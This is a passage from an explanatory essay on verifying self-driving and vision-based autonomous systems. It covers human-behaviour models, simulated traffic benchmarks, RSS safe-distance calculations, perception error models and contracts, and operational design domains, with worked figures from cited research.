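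These are good results for a slow robot near one person, but the walkers were recorded and could not react to it. A car has less time to respond, and this method only works after the person has done something surprising. Someone walking to an unlisted goal just beyond a listed one looks rational until they pass the listed one. A low β also doesn't reveal where the person is going. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) suggests that a robot could then stop and ask, which is reasonable when it is carrying something with a person but not when a car is halfway across a junction.

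The formula's predictions also depend on how the modeller counts the options, a weakness that *LESS is More* (2020) points out. If a person can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both routes are equally good, the formula gives each a probability of 50 per cent. If the modeller lists nine nearly identical routes on the right, the probability of going left drops to 10 per cent, although nothing about the person has changed.

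People can also be irrational in ways that β doesn't describe, such as looking only a few steps ahead. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that had the correct model of a person's irrationality with robots that always used the Boltzmann model. Using the wrong model harmed the robots' estimates of what people wanted far more than the irrationality itself did. The Boltzmann model is still in use. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) starts from a finite set of goals and a finite set of values for β, though it allows both to change over time.

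### Learned traffic

Engineers can avoid listing goals by training a model on recordings of traffic. The model can predict what nearby vehicles will do during a drive, or control the simulated road users a car meets in testing. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known comparison of simulated road users in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*. They wanted simulated behaviour that fell between the results of two older methods. Vehicles that replay a recording keep to their path whatever the tested car does, so they look much more aggressive than real drivers. Vehicles that follow simple hand-written rules give way too readily.

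Each entry receives about one second of recorded traffic and a map, and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists ten features for comparison with the recording, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and running red lights. The real scene only happened once, so the score measures how probable the recorded future was, judging by the 32 simulated ones. If a real car was in a certain speed range at a certain moment, and 16 of the 32 simulations also put it there, the likelihood is about one half. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, give the formula in full:

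score = Σ_d w_d × (geometric mean of the likelihoods for feature d)

The mean covers all the road users and moments that count, and w_d is the weight of feature d. Collisions have a larger weight than most features because they are critical to safety, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

Most of the results below come from a comparison in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026). The RLFTSim score is from Ahmadi and colleagues.

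| Simulated road users | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | 0.3985 |
| Lu and colleagues' steerable model | 0.7145 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7855 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7867 |
| The recorded future itself | 0.8330 |

The last row shows roughly how high a score can go, although Lu and colleagues credit it to a 2024 paper and Waymo changed the metric in 2025. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that the rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 version. Learned models are clearly better than simple rules, but the leaders' scores are now almost the same. Ahmadi and colleagues trained their model using the metric itself as the reward, and they warn that the plateau may partly reflect flaws in the metric. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is holding no formal contest in 2026, though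 the leaderboards remain open.

A high score is weak evidence that a simulator is good enough for a safety argument. Suppose drivers do something dangerous in one scene out of 10,000, and a simulator never reproduces it. The test set has 44,920 scenes, so four or five of them would contain the behaviour. Scoring zero on all of them would lower the average by less than 0.0001, which is smaller than the standard error of about 0.0003 that Ahmadi and colleagues report on a set of similar size. The benchmark also leaves out anyone who comes into view after the simulation starts, so it cannot include a child who runs out from behind a parked van.

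How safe a car appears in simulation also depends on how the other simulated vehicles drive, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues found in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). They trained a driving policy by self-play, in which copies of the policy drive all the other vehicles. The policy's collision rate was 1.0 per cent among its copies and 2.7 per cent among recordings of human traffic, where it was at fault in most of the collisions. It had learned to drive among agents that shared its habits, and people drive differently.

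Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to the training cut the at-fault rate from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. SMART, a model trained to imitate human driving on 52 days of data, had a rate of 1.6 per cent. The recorded drivers couldn't swerve or brake to avoid a crash, so these rates don't estimate performance on real roads. But they show that a policy can look nearly perfect in a simulator where the other drivers behave like it.

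Testers also want to control how aggressively simulated drivers behave. Lu and colleagues' model has settings for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration, though using them makes the driving somewhat less realistic. An early version lowered speeds mostly by stopping vehicles, leaving 76 per cent of them at a standstill. Its measured response to the speed setting was six times as large as the final model's, so a tester who checked only that response would have considered it a success.

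### Bounds on reasonable behaviour

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which sets limits on what other drivers may reasonably do rather than predicting what they will do. It requires the automated car to be safe against everything within those limits. RSS is based on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Its rules include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and being careful where visibility is poor.

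For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during that time, and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it starts to brake, and by then its speed is 22 metres per second. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car needs 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

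Comparing the two stopping distances is enough, because the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has one response time before it must brake by at least b, and it keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this will never hit the one in front, provided the front car never brakes harder than B or reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of the rules for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other. With the same figures and equal braking, two cars meeting head-on in one lane need 163 metres, because each needs 81.5 metres to stop.

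The 25 metres subtracted comes from the assumption about the front car. If the front car stops instantly, perhaps because it has hit a stationary lorry, the safe distance becomes 81.5 metres. If a car following 56.5 metres behind accelerated during its response time and then braked at 4 m/s², it would hit the wreck at about 14 metres per second, or 51 km/h. Hard braking alone can also break the assumption. The shortest stopping distance Seshia quotes from this speed is 24 metres, which requires braking slightly harder than 8 m/s².

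The other parameters leave some safety margin. If the following car held its speed during the response time and then braked at 8 m/s², it would stop in 45 metres and miss the wreck. The proof guarantees only what follows from the stated limits, but a car will often do better than the guarantee.

Always keeping an 81.5-metre gap would be safer, but the road would carry fewer cars. If every car were five metres long and kept exactly the required gap, a lane would carry about 1,170 cars an hour with 56.5-metre gaps and 830 with 81.5-metre gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic cannot flow normally if cars treat every car ahead as stationary. They want regulators to set the limits, with different values for wet or icy roads. The engineering standard IEEE 2846 also concerns which behaviour by other road users an automated vehicle's safety model should treat as reasonably foreseeable.

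Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to guarantee that a car never causes an accident, and that there would be no accidents if everybody followed the rules. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, and a car surrounded by traffic is as exposed to other drivers' mistakes as it would be without RSS. Rules about distance also don't cover how a car must respond to a police officer's hand signal or a stopped school bus.

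I still think RSS is the most useful of these approaches for a safety argument, because its assumptions are expressed as a few numbers that a regulator can dispute and an engineer can check against recordings. Nobody can read a learned model's assumptions, because they are spread across millions of parameters.

### People respond to the car

The parameters for noisy rationality, learned models and RSS limits usually come from records of how people drive. But people may drive differently around an automated car, so records from before its arrival may not show how they will behave around it.

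The largest field comparison so far is by Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. They searched 25,906 recorded scenes from Waymo's cars for cut-ins, where a human driver moves into the lane just ahead of another vehicle, and found 706 in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human drivers nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 in front of the human drivers. The difference remained when they compared cases with similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres).

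Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may take advantage of a car they know will give way, or they may have correctly judged that it brakes reliably. The recordings can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out a third, that Waymo's cars leave more room ahead and so attract a different mix of cut-ins.

The danger is also less clear than the medians suggest. Only 9.1 per cent of cut-ins in front of the Waymo car left a gap under five metres, compared with 14.4 per cent in front of human-driven cars. The paper treats the higher speed of the drivers cutting in as a sign of exploitation, but a car that cuts in faster than the one behind it is pulling away, which makes a short gap safer. The study is better evidence that people treat the Waymo car differently than that they put it at greater risk. The difference matters to a modeller either way, because a simulator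 that took its gaps from human traffic would use the wrong figure.

Smaller experiments had similar results. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field test in which 18 participants accepted smaller gaps around automated cars than around human-driven ones. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), every driver who noticed that the automated vehicles behaved differently changed their own driving. Some kept a larger distance or waited for the other vehicle to act first.

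Researchers do not fully agree on the cause. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites researchers who argue that people respond to how much they trust the technology, not to how the car drives. If they are right, a news story about a crash could suddenly change how people behave around a fleet, even if the fleet's software stayed the same.

An automated car's driving style seems to affect how people drive around it. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) put people in a driving simulator with automated cars that yielded, did not yield or responded to the human driver. People's acceleration differed significantly between the three. A single model of how humans react to automated cars is therefore not enough, because their reactions depend on what the software does and can change when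 it is updated.

Human drivers' reactions to new driving software can make simulation an unreliable test of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts the accident rate of one driving policy to within 10⁻⁹. The developer then replaces that policy with one that, with probability 10⁻⁸, behaves oddly, confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator doesn't model their reaction because no driver had faced that behaviour before, so it misses a risk ten times its supposed margin of error. They conclude that checking whether a simulator matches reality is as hard as checking the driving policy itself.

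Traffic models learned from data have this problem too. The recordings behind Waymo's challenge come from Waymo's own cars, so they show how people responded to the software of the time, and people may respond differently to new software. Conformal prediction, which turns a predictor's past errors into a safety margin, has the same problem because its usual guarantee requires new cases to resemble the old ones. AI agents also adapt, and those working together influence one another.

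In practice, developers can keep collecting data after release and update the model of other drivers whenever the car's behaviour changes. But each update may change people's behaviour again, and the process may never settle down.

### Exploiting a cautious car

Some people will take advantage of a car that always gives way. Suppose a driver gains g by cutting in if the other car yields, and loses L if it doesn't. If q is the chance that it won't yield, cutting in is worthwhile when

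(1 − q)g > qL

If a crash is a thousand times as bad as the time saved is good, cutting in front of another car makes sense only when the chance that it won't yield is below about 1 in 1,000. A human driver might be angry or looking at a phone, so the risk may be too high. If the car always yields, that chance is zero, and cutting in makes sense however bad a crash would be. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Adam Millard-Ball that reached this conclusion using game theory. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* adds evidence from driving studies, in which people merged abruptly in front of automated cars and aggressive drivers were more likely to exploit them.

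Under RSS, a driver who cuts in recklessly is to blame, but the automated car still has to restore the safe gap. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the human driver cuts in 7.6 metres ahead and holds that speed. With the same parameters as before, an automated car that braked at once at 4 m/s² would have to slow to about 12.5 metres per second before the gap was safe again. By then the gap would be nearly 15 metres, enough for another driver to move in.

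Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether automated cars should vary their behaviour a little, so that drivers can't count on them to yield, without making collisions more likely. This seems hard. If the car always brakes in the end, regular drivers will learn that it will yield, and if it sometimes doesn't brake, it risks a collision to deter them. A car could instead keep a shorter gap by assuming gentler braking from the vehicle ahead, but then its guarantee would cover fewer real events.

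A driver who wants to crash is even harder to handle. If that driver cuts in 7.6 metres ahead at 20 metres per second and immediately brakes as hard as possible, a car behind with equally good brakes must start braking within 0.38 seconds to avoid a collision. Under RSS, the driver who cut in is to blame for that crash, but RSS does not guarantee that the car behind can avoid it.

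## Modelling what the sensors report

The formula for a safe following distance uses the true gap and speeds, but a car has only what its sensors report. If its camera misses a vehicle that has just cut in, the car has no gap measurement to put into the formula. An environment model therefore needs a sensor model, which describes the readings that each state of the environment can produce.

Seshia models the sensors as a map Σ from environment states to readings. The map is nondeterministic, meaning it can allow several readings for one state. For a laser sensor accurate to 5 centimetres, Σ would allow every reading from 19.95 to 20.05 metres for a van 20 metres away.

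This definition needs a complete list of possible states, and nobody has one for a street. For that case, Seshia redefines Σ as the set of all sequences of readings that the sensors could physically produce in some environment. The laser sensor in his example has a range of 300 metres, so no sequence in the set contains a reading of 400 metres.

The specification then has to change too, because a car can't check a rule that covers objects it doesn't know about. It can instead check a weaker rule, that in the next few seconds it will not hit anything it has sensed. Seshia allows this substitution only if obeying the weaker rule guarantees that the car also obeys the original one in every environment that fits Σ. His example meets this condition because he assumes the laser covers the whole scene perfectly. Without that assumption, a car could obey the weaker rule and still hit a fire hose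 it never sensed.

### Why "pedestrian" has no definition in pixels

A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Each number has 256 possible values, so there are 256^1,800,000 possible images, or about 10^4,334,832. The thirty road attributes considered earlier had only about 10¹⁸ combinations. Many image-recognition networks take smaller images of 224 by 224 pixels, but Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, still puts the number of possible images of that size at about 10^362,000. Almost all of these images are speckle that no camera on a road would record, but no formula separates them from the images a camera could record.

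A verifier also needs the right answer for each image. Hsieh's example is lane markings, which look different depending on the light, the road surface and the colour of the paint. Pedestrians vary far more, since they may carry umbrellas, wear costumes or stand half hidden behind cars. A life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus can produce the same pixels as a real person standing in front of it. No rule based on pixels alone can be right in both cases, because whether a pedestrian is present depends on what is actually in the street.

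Hsieh avoids the problem by treating the camera and the neural network as a single component. Its input is the true state of the world and its output is an estimate of a quantity such as the car's distance from the centre of the lane. The estimate is correct if it is close to the true distance, which engineers can measure.

Many verification tools check that a network's output stays the same when every pixel changes by a small amount. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) argue that this misses the structure of many real effects. If a camera tilts enough to shift the picture by one pixel, pixels at the edge of a white line can go from nearly black to nearly white. A per-pixel limit loose enough to allow that change would allow almost any image. They model the geometric change itself, which leaves a much smaller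 set of images to check.

### Different worlds, the same reading

A sensor model also works backwards. For a reading y, the states that could have produced it are

Σ⁻¹(y) = { x : y is in Σ(x) }

A controller that receives only y will do the same thing in all of these states, so its action has to be safe in every one. Earlier readings can rule out some of these states, but several things keep the set large.

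Occlusion is the most familiar limit on what sensors can report. A parked van with nobody behind it looks the same as one with a child behind it. Suppose the child could step out 10 metres ahead of a car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². The car can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 7 m/s (25 km/h) or less. A car that treats the hidden space as empty can go faster, but its safety depends on an assumption that its sensors can't check.

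In fog, a sensor reading of "no vehicle ahead" can mean that the road is empty or that the fog is hiding a vehicle. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *Refining Perception Contracts* that glare from a low sun could also stop an automated landing system from detecting the runway markings it used, even when the general light level was close to ideal.

Reflections can make a sensor report objects where there are none. If a laser pulse bounces off a shop window, hits a parked car and returns the same way, the sensor places the car behind the glass.

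An attacker can also create a false reading, which is called spoofing. A laser sensor works out distance from the time a pulse takes to return, so a pulse sent from the roadside at the right moment can look like an obstacle. Records of ordinary driving are little help in estimating how likely this is, because attackers can choose the worst moment to do it.

A second type of sensor often helps, because the true state has to fit both readings. Radar works better than a camera in fog, and a laser sensor can detect that a photograph on a bus is flat. But neither a camera nor a laser can detect the child behind the van.

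### Ten misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of frames, and the car fails to brake in time only if the detector misses the pedestrian in ten consecutive frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of this is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible for any fleet. But misses are usually not independent, because whatever causes a miss in one frame is likely to be present in the next.

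| Cause of the misses | Misses per frame | Ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Pure chance, independent in every frame | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Glare in 2% of encounters, where the detector misses half the frames at random | 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The detector never recognises 1% of pedestrians | 1% | 10⁻² |

Counting only misses per frame would give 1 per cent in all three cases, although the chance of an accident differs by a factor of up to 10¹⁸. The last case is realistic because a detector that has trouble with bright yellow clothing, as in Koopman's example, will have trouble in every frame that shows a person in a yellow coat.

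A model of multiple sensors needs to describe how their errors occur together as well as how often they occur. If a camera and a laser sensor each miss 1 per cent of objects and their errors are independent, they both miss 1 object in 10,000. If thick fog causes all the misses, they can both miss 1 in 100.

### Error tables and TaxiNet

Engineers can replace the full sensor model with a table of how often the perception system gives each answer in each true state. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet looks at a picture of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the distances into five ranges and the headings into three, and tested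 the network on 11,108 images with known answers. These were the results for heading:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They put this table and a similar one for position into a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. At each step the model draws a reading from the row for the true state, the controller acts on that reading, and the aircraft moves. The run fails if the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

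An aircraft that starts on the centre line and heading straight can fail in two steps. First, TaxiNet reads the position correctly (84.2 per cent) but the heading as left (30.4 per cent), with a combined probability of 25.6 per cent. The controller turns right, so the aircraft is now to the right of the line and heading right. TaxiNet then reads the position as central (33.9 per cent) and the heading as left (10.7 per cent), with a combined probability of 3.6 per cent. The controller turns right again, and the aircraft's heading exceeds 35 degrees. The probability of this route is 0.256 × 0.036, or about 0.9 per cent. A program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all the routes to failure.

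The method takes little computation and works for a network of any size, but its results depend on the accuracy of the table. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution. The zero in the table is also doubtful. TaxiNet classified none of 2,101 left-heading images as right-heading, but this shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.14 per cent.

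Lighting turned out to matter a great deal. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the images into bright and dark ones and made a table for each. TaxiNet's accuracy on heading was 91.25 per cent in bright images and 53.87 per cent in dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case chance of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft with at least a 90 per cent chance of starting on the line and heading straight:

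| Lighting | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single table for all the images. Judging by the accuracy figures, about 57 per cent of the images were dark. If 57 per cent of trips were dark throughout and the rest bright throughout, the average chance of failure would be about 33 per cent, close to the 30.7 per cent from the single table. The single table gets the average about right but does not show that nearly all the risk of failure is in the dark.

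Correlation between errors has little effect on the average here because TaxiNet often makes mistakes and two in quick succession can cause a failure. It matters much more when errors are rare and an accident requires a long run of them, as with the ten missed frames. Watson and colleagues' model still treats errors as independent within each kind of lighting, but a patch of worn paint might cause errors in every frame until the aircraft has passed it.

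A table made at one airport may also be wrong at another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) give each error rate a range instead of a single value. They then use data from the new environment to calculate the probability that its error rates fall within those ranges. If this probability is high, the original safety result probably still holds there. Their method can therefore test the assumption that the environment has not changed, but it needs representative data from the new environment.

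### Perception contracts

A perception contract sets limits on the error instead of giving probabilities. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, developed an early version for a lane-keeping vehicle and a robot that drives along rows of corn. In the later definition by Li and colleagues, the contract M gives a set of permitted readings M(x) for each true state x and has to meet two conditions:

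- Conformance: in all the stated environmental conditions, the reading in state x is one of those in M(x).
- Correctness: the system meets its safety requirement whichever readings in M(x) it receives.

If correctness and conformance both hold, the system is safe in the stated conditions. Engineers can prove correctness mathematically, because it involves only the contract, the controller and the laws of motion. Conformance depends on the camera, the network and the weather, so they can only estimate it from samples. A contract allows any reading within its limits at every step, including the worst, so it covers ten bad readings in a row without assuming that errors are independent.

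Li and colleagues applied this to a simulated camera-guided aircraft landing, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. They varied the brightness of the surroundings and the angle of the sun. Their algorithm began with the full range of lighting conditions and removed those in which perception errors were large, until it could prove that the aircraft would stay within its approach path.

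They wanted at least 90 per cent of readings to conform. The number of samples they needed was

n = ln(1/δ) / 2ε²

where ε is the permitted gap between the measured and true conformance rates, and δ is the chance that the gap is larger. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, n is about 34,500. They used 40,000, and 92.4 per cent of the readings conformed.

All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions were safe, while 8 of the 10 in the conditions the algorithm had removed broke the safety requirement. In a second study, a drone flying through gates in a simulated laboratory had no failures in 20 flights under the approved conditions and 19 failures in 20 flights outside them.

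These results support using contracts to identify dangerous conditions, but they don't guarantee safety. In the 30 safe landings, 410 of 30,000 readings were outside the contract, an average of about 14 per landing, and the proof doesn't cover a landing with even one such reading. After 30 successes in a row, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is also still nearly 10 per cent.

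The most recent work uses contracts while the vehicle is moving. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), the controller uses the contract in reverse to find which true states could have produced the current reading, then acts as if the most dangerous of them were true. For example, if the camera reports a car 40 metres ahead and the true distance could be anything from 28 to 45 metres, the controller assumes it is 28.

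Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cruise control in several kinds of weather, using 45 scenarios in which the uncorrected system was unsafe. The correction made 33 of them safe and increased average completion time by only 2.8 per cent. They suggest that the other 12 may have failed because the true state was outside the set they had learned from data. The method also relies on experts to choose which environmental factors matter, so it can miss any they leave out.

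### Image generators in place of the camera

Another approach keeps the perception network and replaces only the camera with an image generator. The generator takes a state, such as the distance to an obstacle, and produces the pictures a camera might take in that state. Because the generator is also a neural network, a verifier can calculate limits on its output and follow their effects through the perception network, the controller and the car's motion.

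Early versions used generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators trained against a second network that learns to distinguish their pictures from real ones. A GAN varies its pictures using random numbers with no physical meaning, so when a proof covers a certain range of those numbers, an engineer can't tell which weather or lighting it covers.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replaced the random numbers with physical quantities such as lighting. They compared their generators with earlier GANs on images not used in training. Structural similarity is a standard measure of how alike two images are, and identical images score 1.

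| Scene | Generator | Parameters | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | GAN | 2.76 million | 0.855 |
| Aircraft taxiing | Akinwande and colleagues | 231,000 | 0.904 |
| Emergency braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.489 |
| Emergency braking, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 29,000 | 0.823 |

Akinwande and colleagues then tried to verify that a car would stop before hitting a stationary obstacle, dividing the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For a greyscale version that used a GAN, the best earlier method had left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. They decided every cell, finding that 6,536 were safe and 3,464 had at least one unsafe run. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. With their own colour generator, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found unsafe runs in 3,498 after 550 hours, but had not yet analysed most of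 the rest.

This progress is rapid, but the problem is small. The pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, whereas a 1000 by 600 image has nearly 600 times as many, and the scene contains a single obstacle that doesn't move. Proofs were also harder with a more accurate network. The largest perception network they tried had an average error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for a simpler one, but in about ten hours of computing they verified only 10 cells with the larger network and 120 with the simpler one.

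Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies to the generator and not to a real camera. They trained and tested the generator on frames from a driving simulator, so its images may differ from the simulator's, which may in turn differ from what a camera records on a real road.

### Simulators and the simulation gap

The difference between simulated and real sensor readings, often called the simulation gap, affects most of the evidence in this field. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) notes that the results used to validate AI-based vehicles come largely from simulations.

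Developers commonly reduce the effect of the gap with domain randomisation. They train the perception network on simulated scenes with randomly varied lighting, colours, textures and camera positions, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. This often makes the network more robust, but developers can only randomise what the simulator can produce, so if it can't produce glare, randomisation won't prepare the network for glare.

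The perception system should also make the same mistakes on simulated pictures as on real ones, which matters more than how realistic the pictures look. A picture can look perfect to a person and still lack the faint pattern of noise that confuses a network. Akinwande and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the distances the perception network estimated from the original frames with those it estimated from the generated ones. They plotted the median and the middle half of the estimates, but accidents are more likely to come from the rare, large errors outside that range.

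Since 2025, developers have begun using much larger learned simulators. Many earlier simulators reconstructed a recorded drive in three dimensions, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) explains that the original recording limits what they can show. They struggle with new or fast-changing scenes. OmniDreams generates the sensor readings as the simulation runs, so the readings respond to what the tested car does. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose Genie 3, produces camera and laser readings. Engineers can change a scene by typing a description, and Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also describes a flooded residential area and snow on a tropical road.

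These simulators could remove a serious limit on testing, since companies can't wait for rare events such as meeting an elephant. But the simulators' accuracy is hardest to check for these events, where they are most useful. An engineer can compare a simulated dry street with thousands of recordings, but if the fleet has never met an elephant, no recording can show whether the simulated laser reflects off its skin correctly. Waymo describes the output as high-fidelity, but a safety argument would have to include the perception system's error rates on matched real and simulated scenes, broken down by condition.

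There is some evidence that learned simulators can reveal real faults. Akinwande and colleagues cite a 2026 study of two-armed robots as showing that failures found in these simulators carry over to real systems. A failure found in simulation is therefore worth investigating even if the simulator is imperfect, but finding no failures is weaker evidence, because the simulator may leave out whatever would have caused them.

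### Are sensors easier to model than environments?

Seshia recognises that realistic sensor models are hard to build, but expects them to be easier than environment models because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments. A self-driving car might use cameras, radar, laser sensors, satellite positioning and a few others. Engineers can measure each device's range, resolution and noise in a laboratory and use the results in every car that carries the device.

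This is a good argument about the device, but what a device reports also depends on what is in front of it. The same camera gives different readings in fog, in low sun and beside a mirrored building, so a complete map from states to readings has to include all of these. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about the function that turns a state into an image, because engineers may not know all the environmental factors or how they affect the image. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, make a related point about testing. A tester can't invent a realistic stream of camera images, because each image depends on where the car is and what surrounds it. The tester has to simulate an environment to get the images, so the sensor model is no use without an environment model.

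Seshia's alternative definition has the same difficulty, since the set of sequences that some environment could produce depends on which environments are possible. Engineers can avoid deciding this by making the set too large, for example by including any distance the laser can physically report. But if the set also allows the laser to miss any object at any time, no moving car can be proved safe. To shrink the set, engineers have to make assumptions about the world, such as that every object above a certain size reflects enough light to be detected.

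Seshia's claim therefore holds for the hardware but not for a camera's readings in the open world. Even simple sensors can have this problem. A wheel-speed sensor produces a single number, but at Warsaw what that number meant depended on how much water was on the runway.

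## Writing down the conditions in which the system may operate

Engineers who can't describe the whole environment can limit the system to a part they understand. For an automated vehicle, the operational design domain (ODD) defines that part. If the vehicle never drives in fog, for example, leaving fog out of its sensor model does no harm.

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a document by the engineering society SAE International that also sets out the levels of driving automation. An ODD is the set of conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is specifically designed to operate. It can limit the weather, place and time of day, and require certain kinds of road or traffic to be present or absent. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) quotes almost the same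 wording from an ISO standard. Because each feature has its own ODD, one car might have a motorway feature that works day and night and a parking feature that works in a single garage. Only a level 5 system, which could drive anywhere, would have an unlimited ODD.

No other method in this field can remove so many cases for so little effort as restricting the conditions. If an ODD allowed only two of the four values for each of the thirty road attributes considered earlier, the number of combinations would fall from about 10¹⁸ to about 1.07 billion, and the simulator that needed 36,500 years would finish in 18 minutes. Real ODDs are rarely this simple, and other road users can still behave in many ways under each combination of conditions.

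### Three groups of conditions

The international standard for writing ODDs is ISO 34503. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) divides the conditions into three groups:

- Scenery is everything that stays in its place, including roads, junctions, signs and surfaces. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery too, although they change.
- Environmental conditions are weather, particles in the air, light and data connections.
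- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, so the vehicle's own top speed belongs here.

The standard also distinguishes the ODD, which describes the system, from the target operational domain (TOD), which describes the real conditions in the place where the vehicle will work. Suppose designers build a shuttle for light rain and roundabouts, and a university runs it on a campus with summer cloudbursts and no roundabouts. The unused ability to handle roundabouts is harmless, but the shuttle will encounter cloudbursts, which are in the TOD but outside the ODD.

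ISO is inconsistent about whether the operational design domain (ODD) or the target operational domain (TOD) is usually larger. In one passage it expects the TOD to go beyond the ODD in many cases, and in another it expects the ODD of any system working in a TOD to include all of it. The second is better read as an aim, because ISO also concedes that in practice no ODD will cover everything in the TOD. It therefore calls for an objective boundary between the two and for a fallback when the vehicle leaves its ODD, meaning a simpler and safer behaviour such as stopping at the roadside.

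### An ODD for a campus shuttle

Here is a small ODD for an imaginary shuttle, arranged under ISO's three headings.

| | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | One mapped 3 km loop; asphalt, dry or wet, with or without fallen leaves; slopes up to 10% | Ice, snow, standing water, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight; rain up to 2.5 mm per hour; 3 to 35°C | Fog |
| Dynamic elements | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians; shuttle speed up to 15 km/h | Trams |

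It also has one conditional rule, which limits the shuttle to 10 km/h when rainfall exceeds 1 mm per hour. ISO 34503 provides for all three kinds of statement, under the names inclusion, exclusion and conditional.

The table doesn't list smoke, so if smoke from a bonfire drifts across the loop, whether the shuttle may keep driving depends on the rule for unlisted conditions. Skoglund and colleagues distinguish two. A restrictive ODD includes only what its author has explicitly listed, so smoke is outside it and the shuttle should stop. A permissive ODD includes everything its author has not explicitly excluded, so the shuttle may drive on, even though nobody has tested it in smoke.

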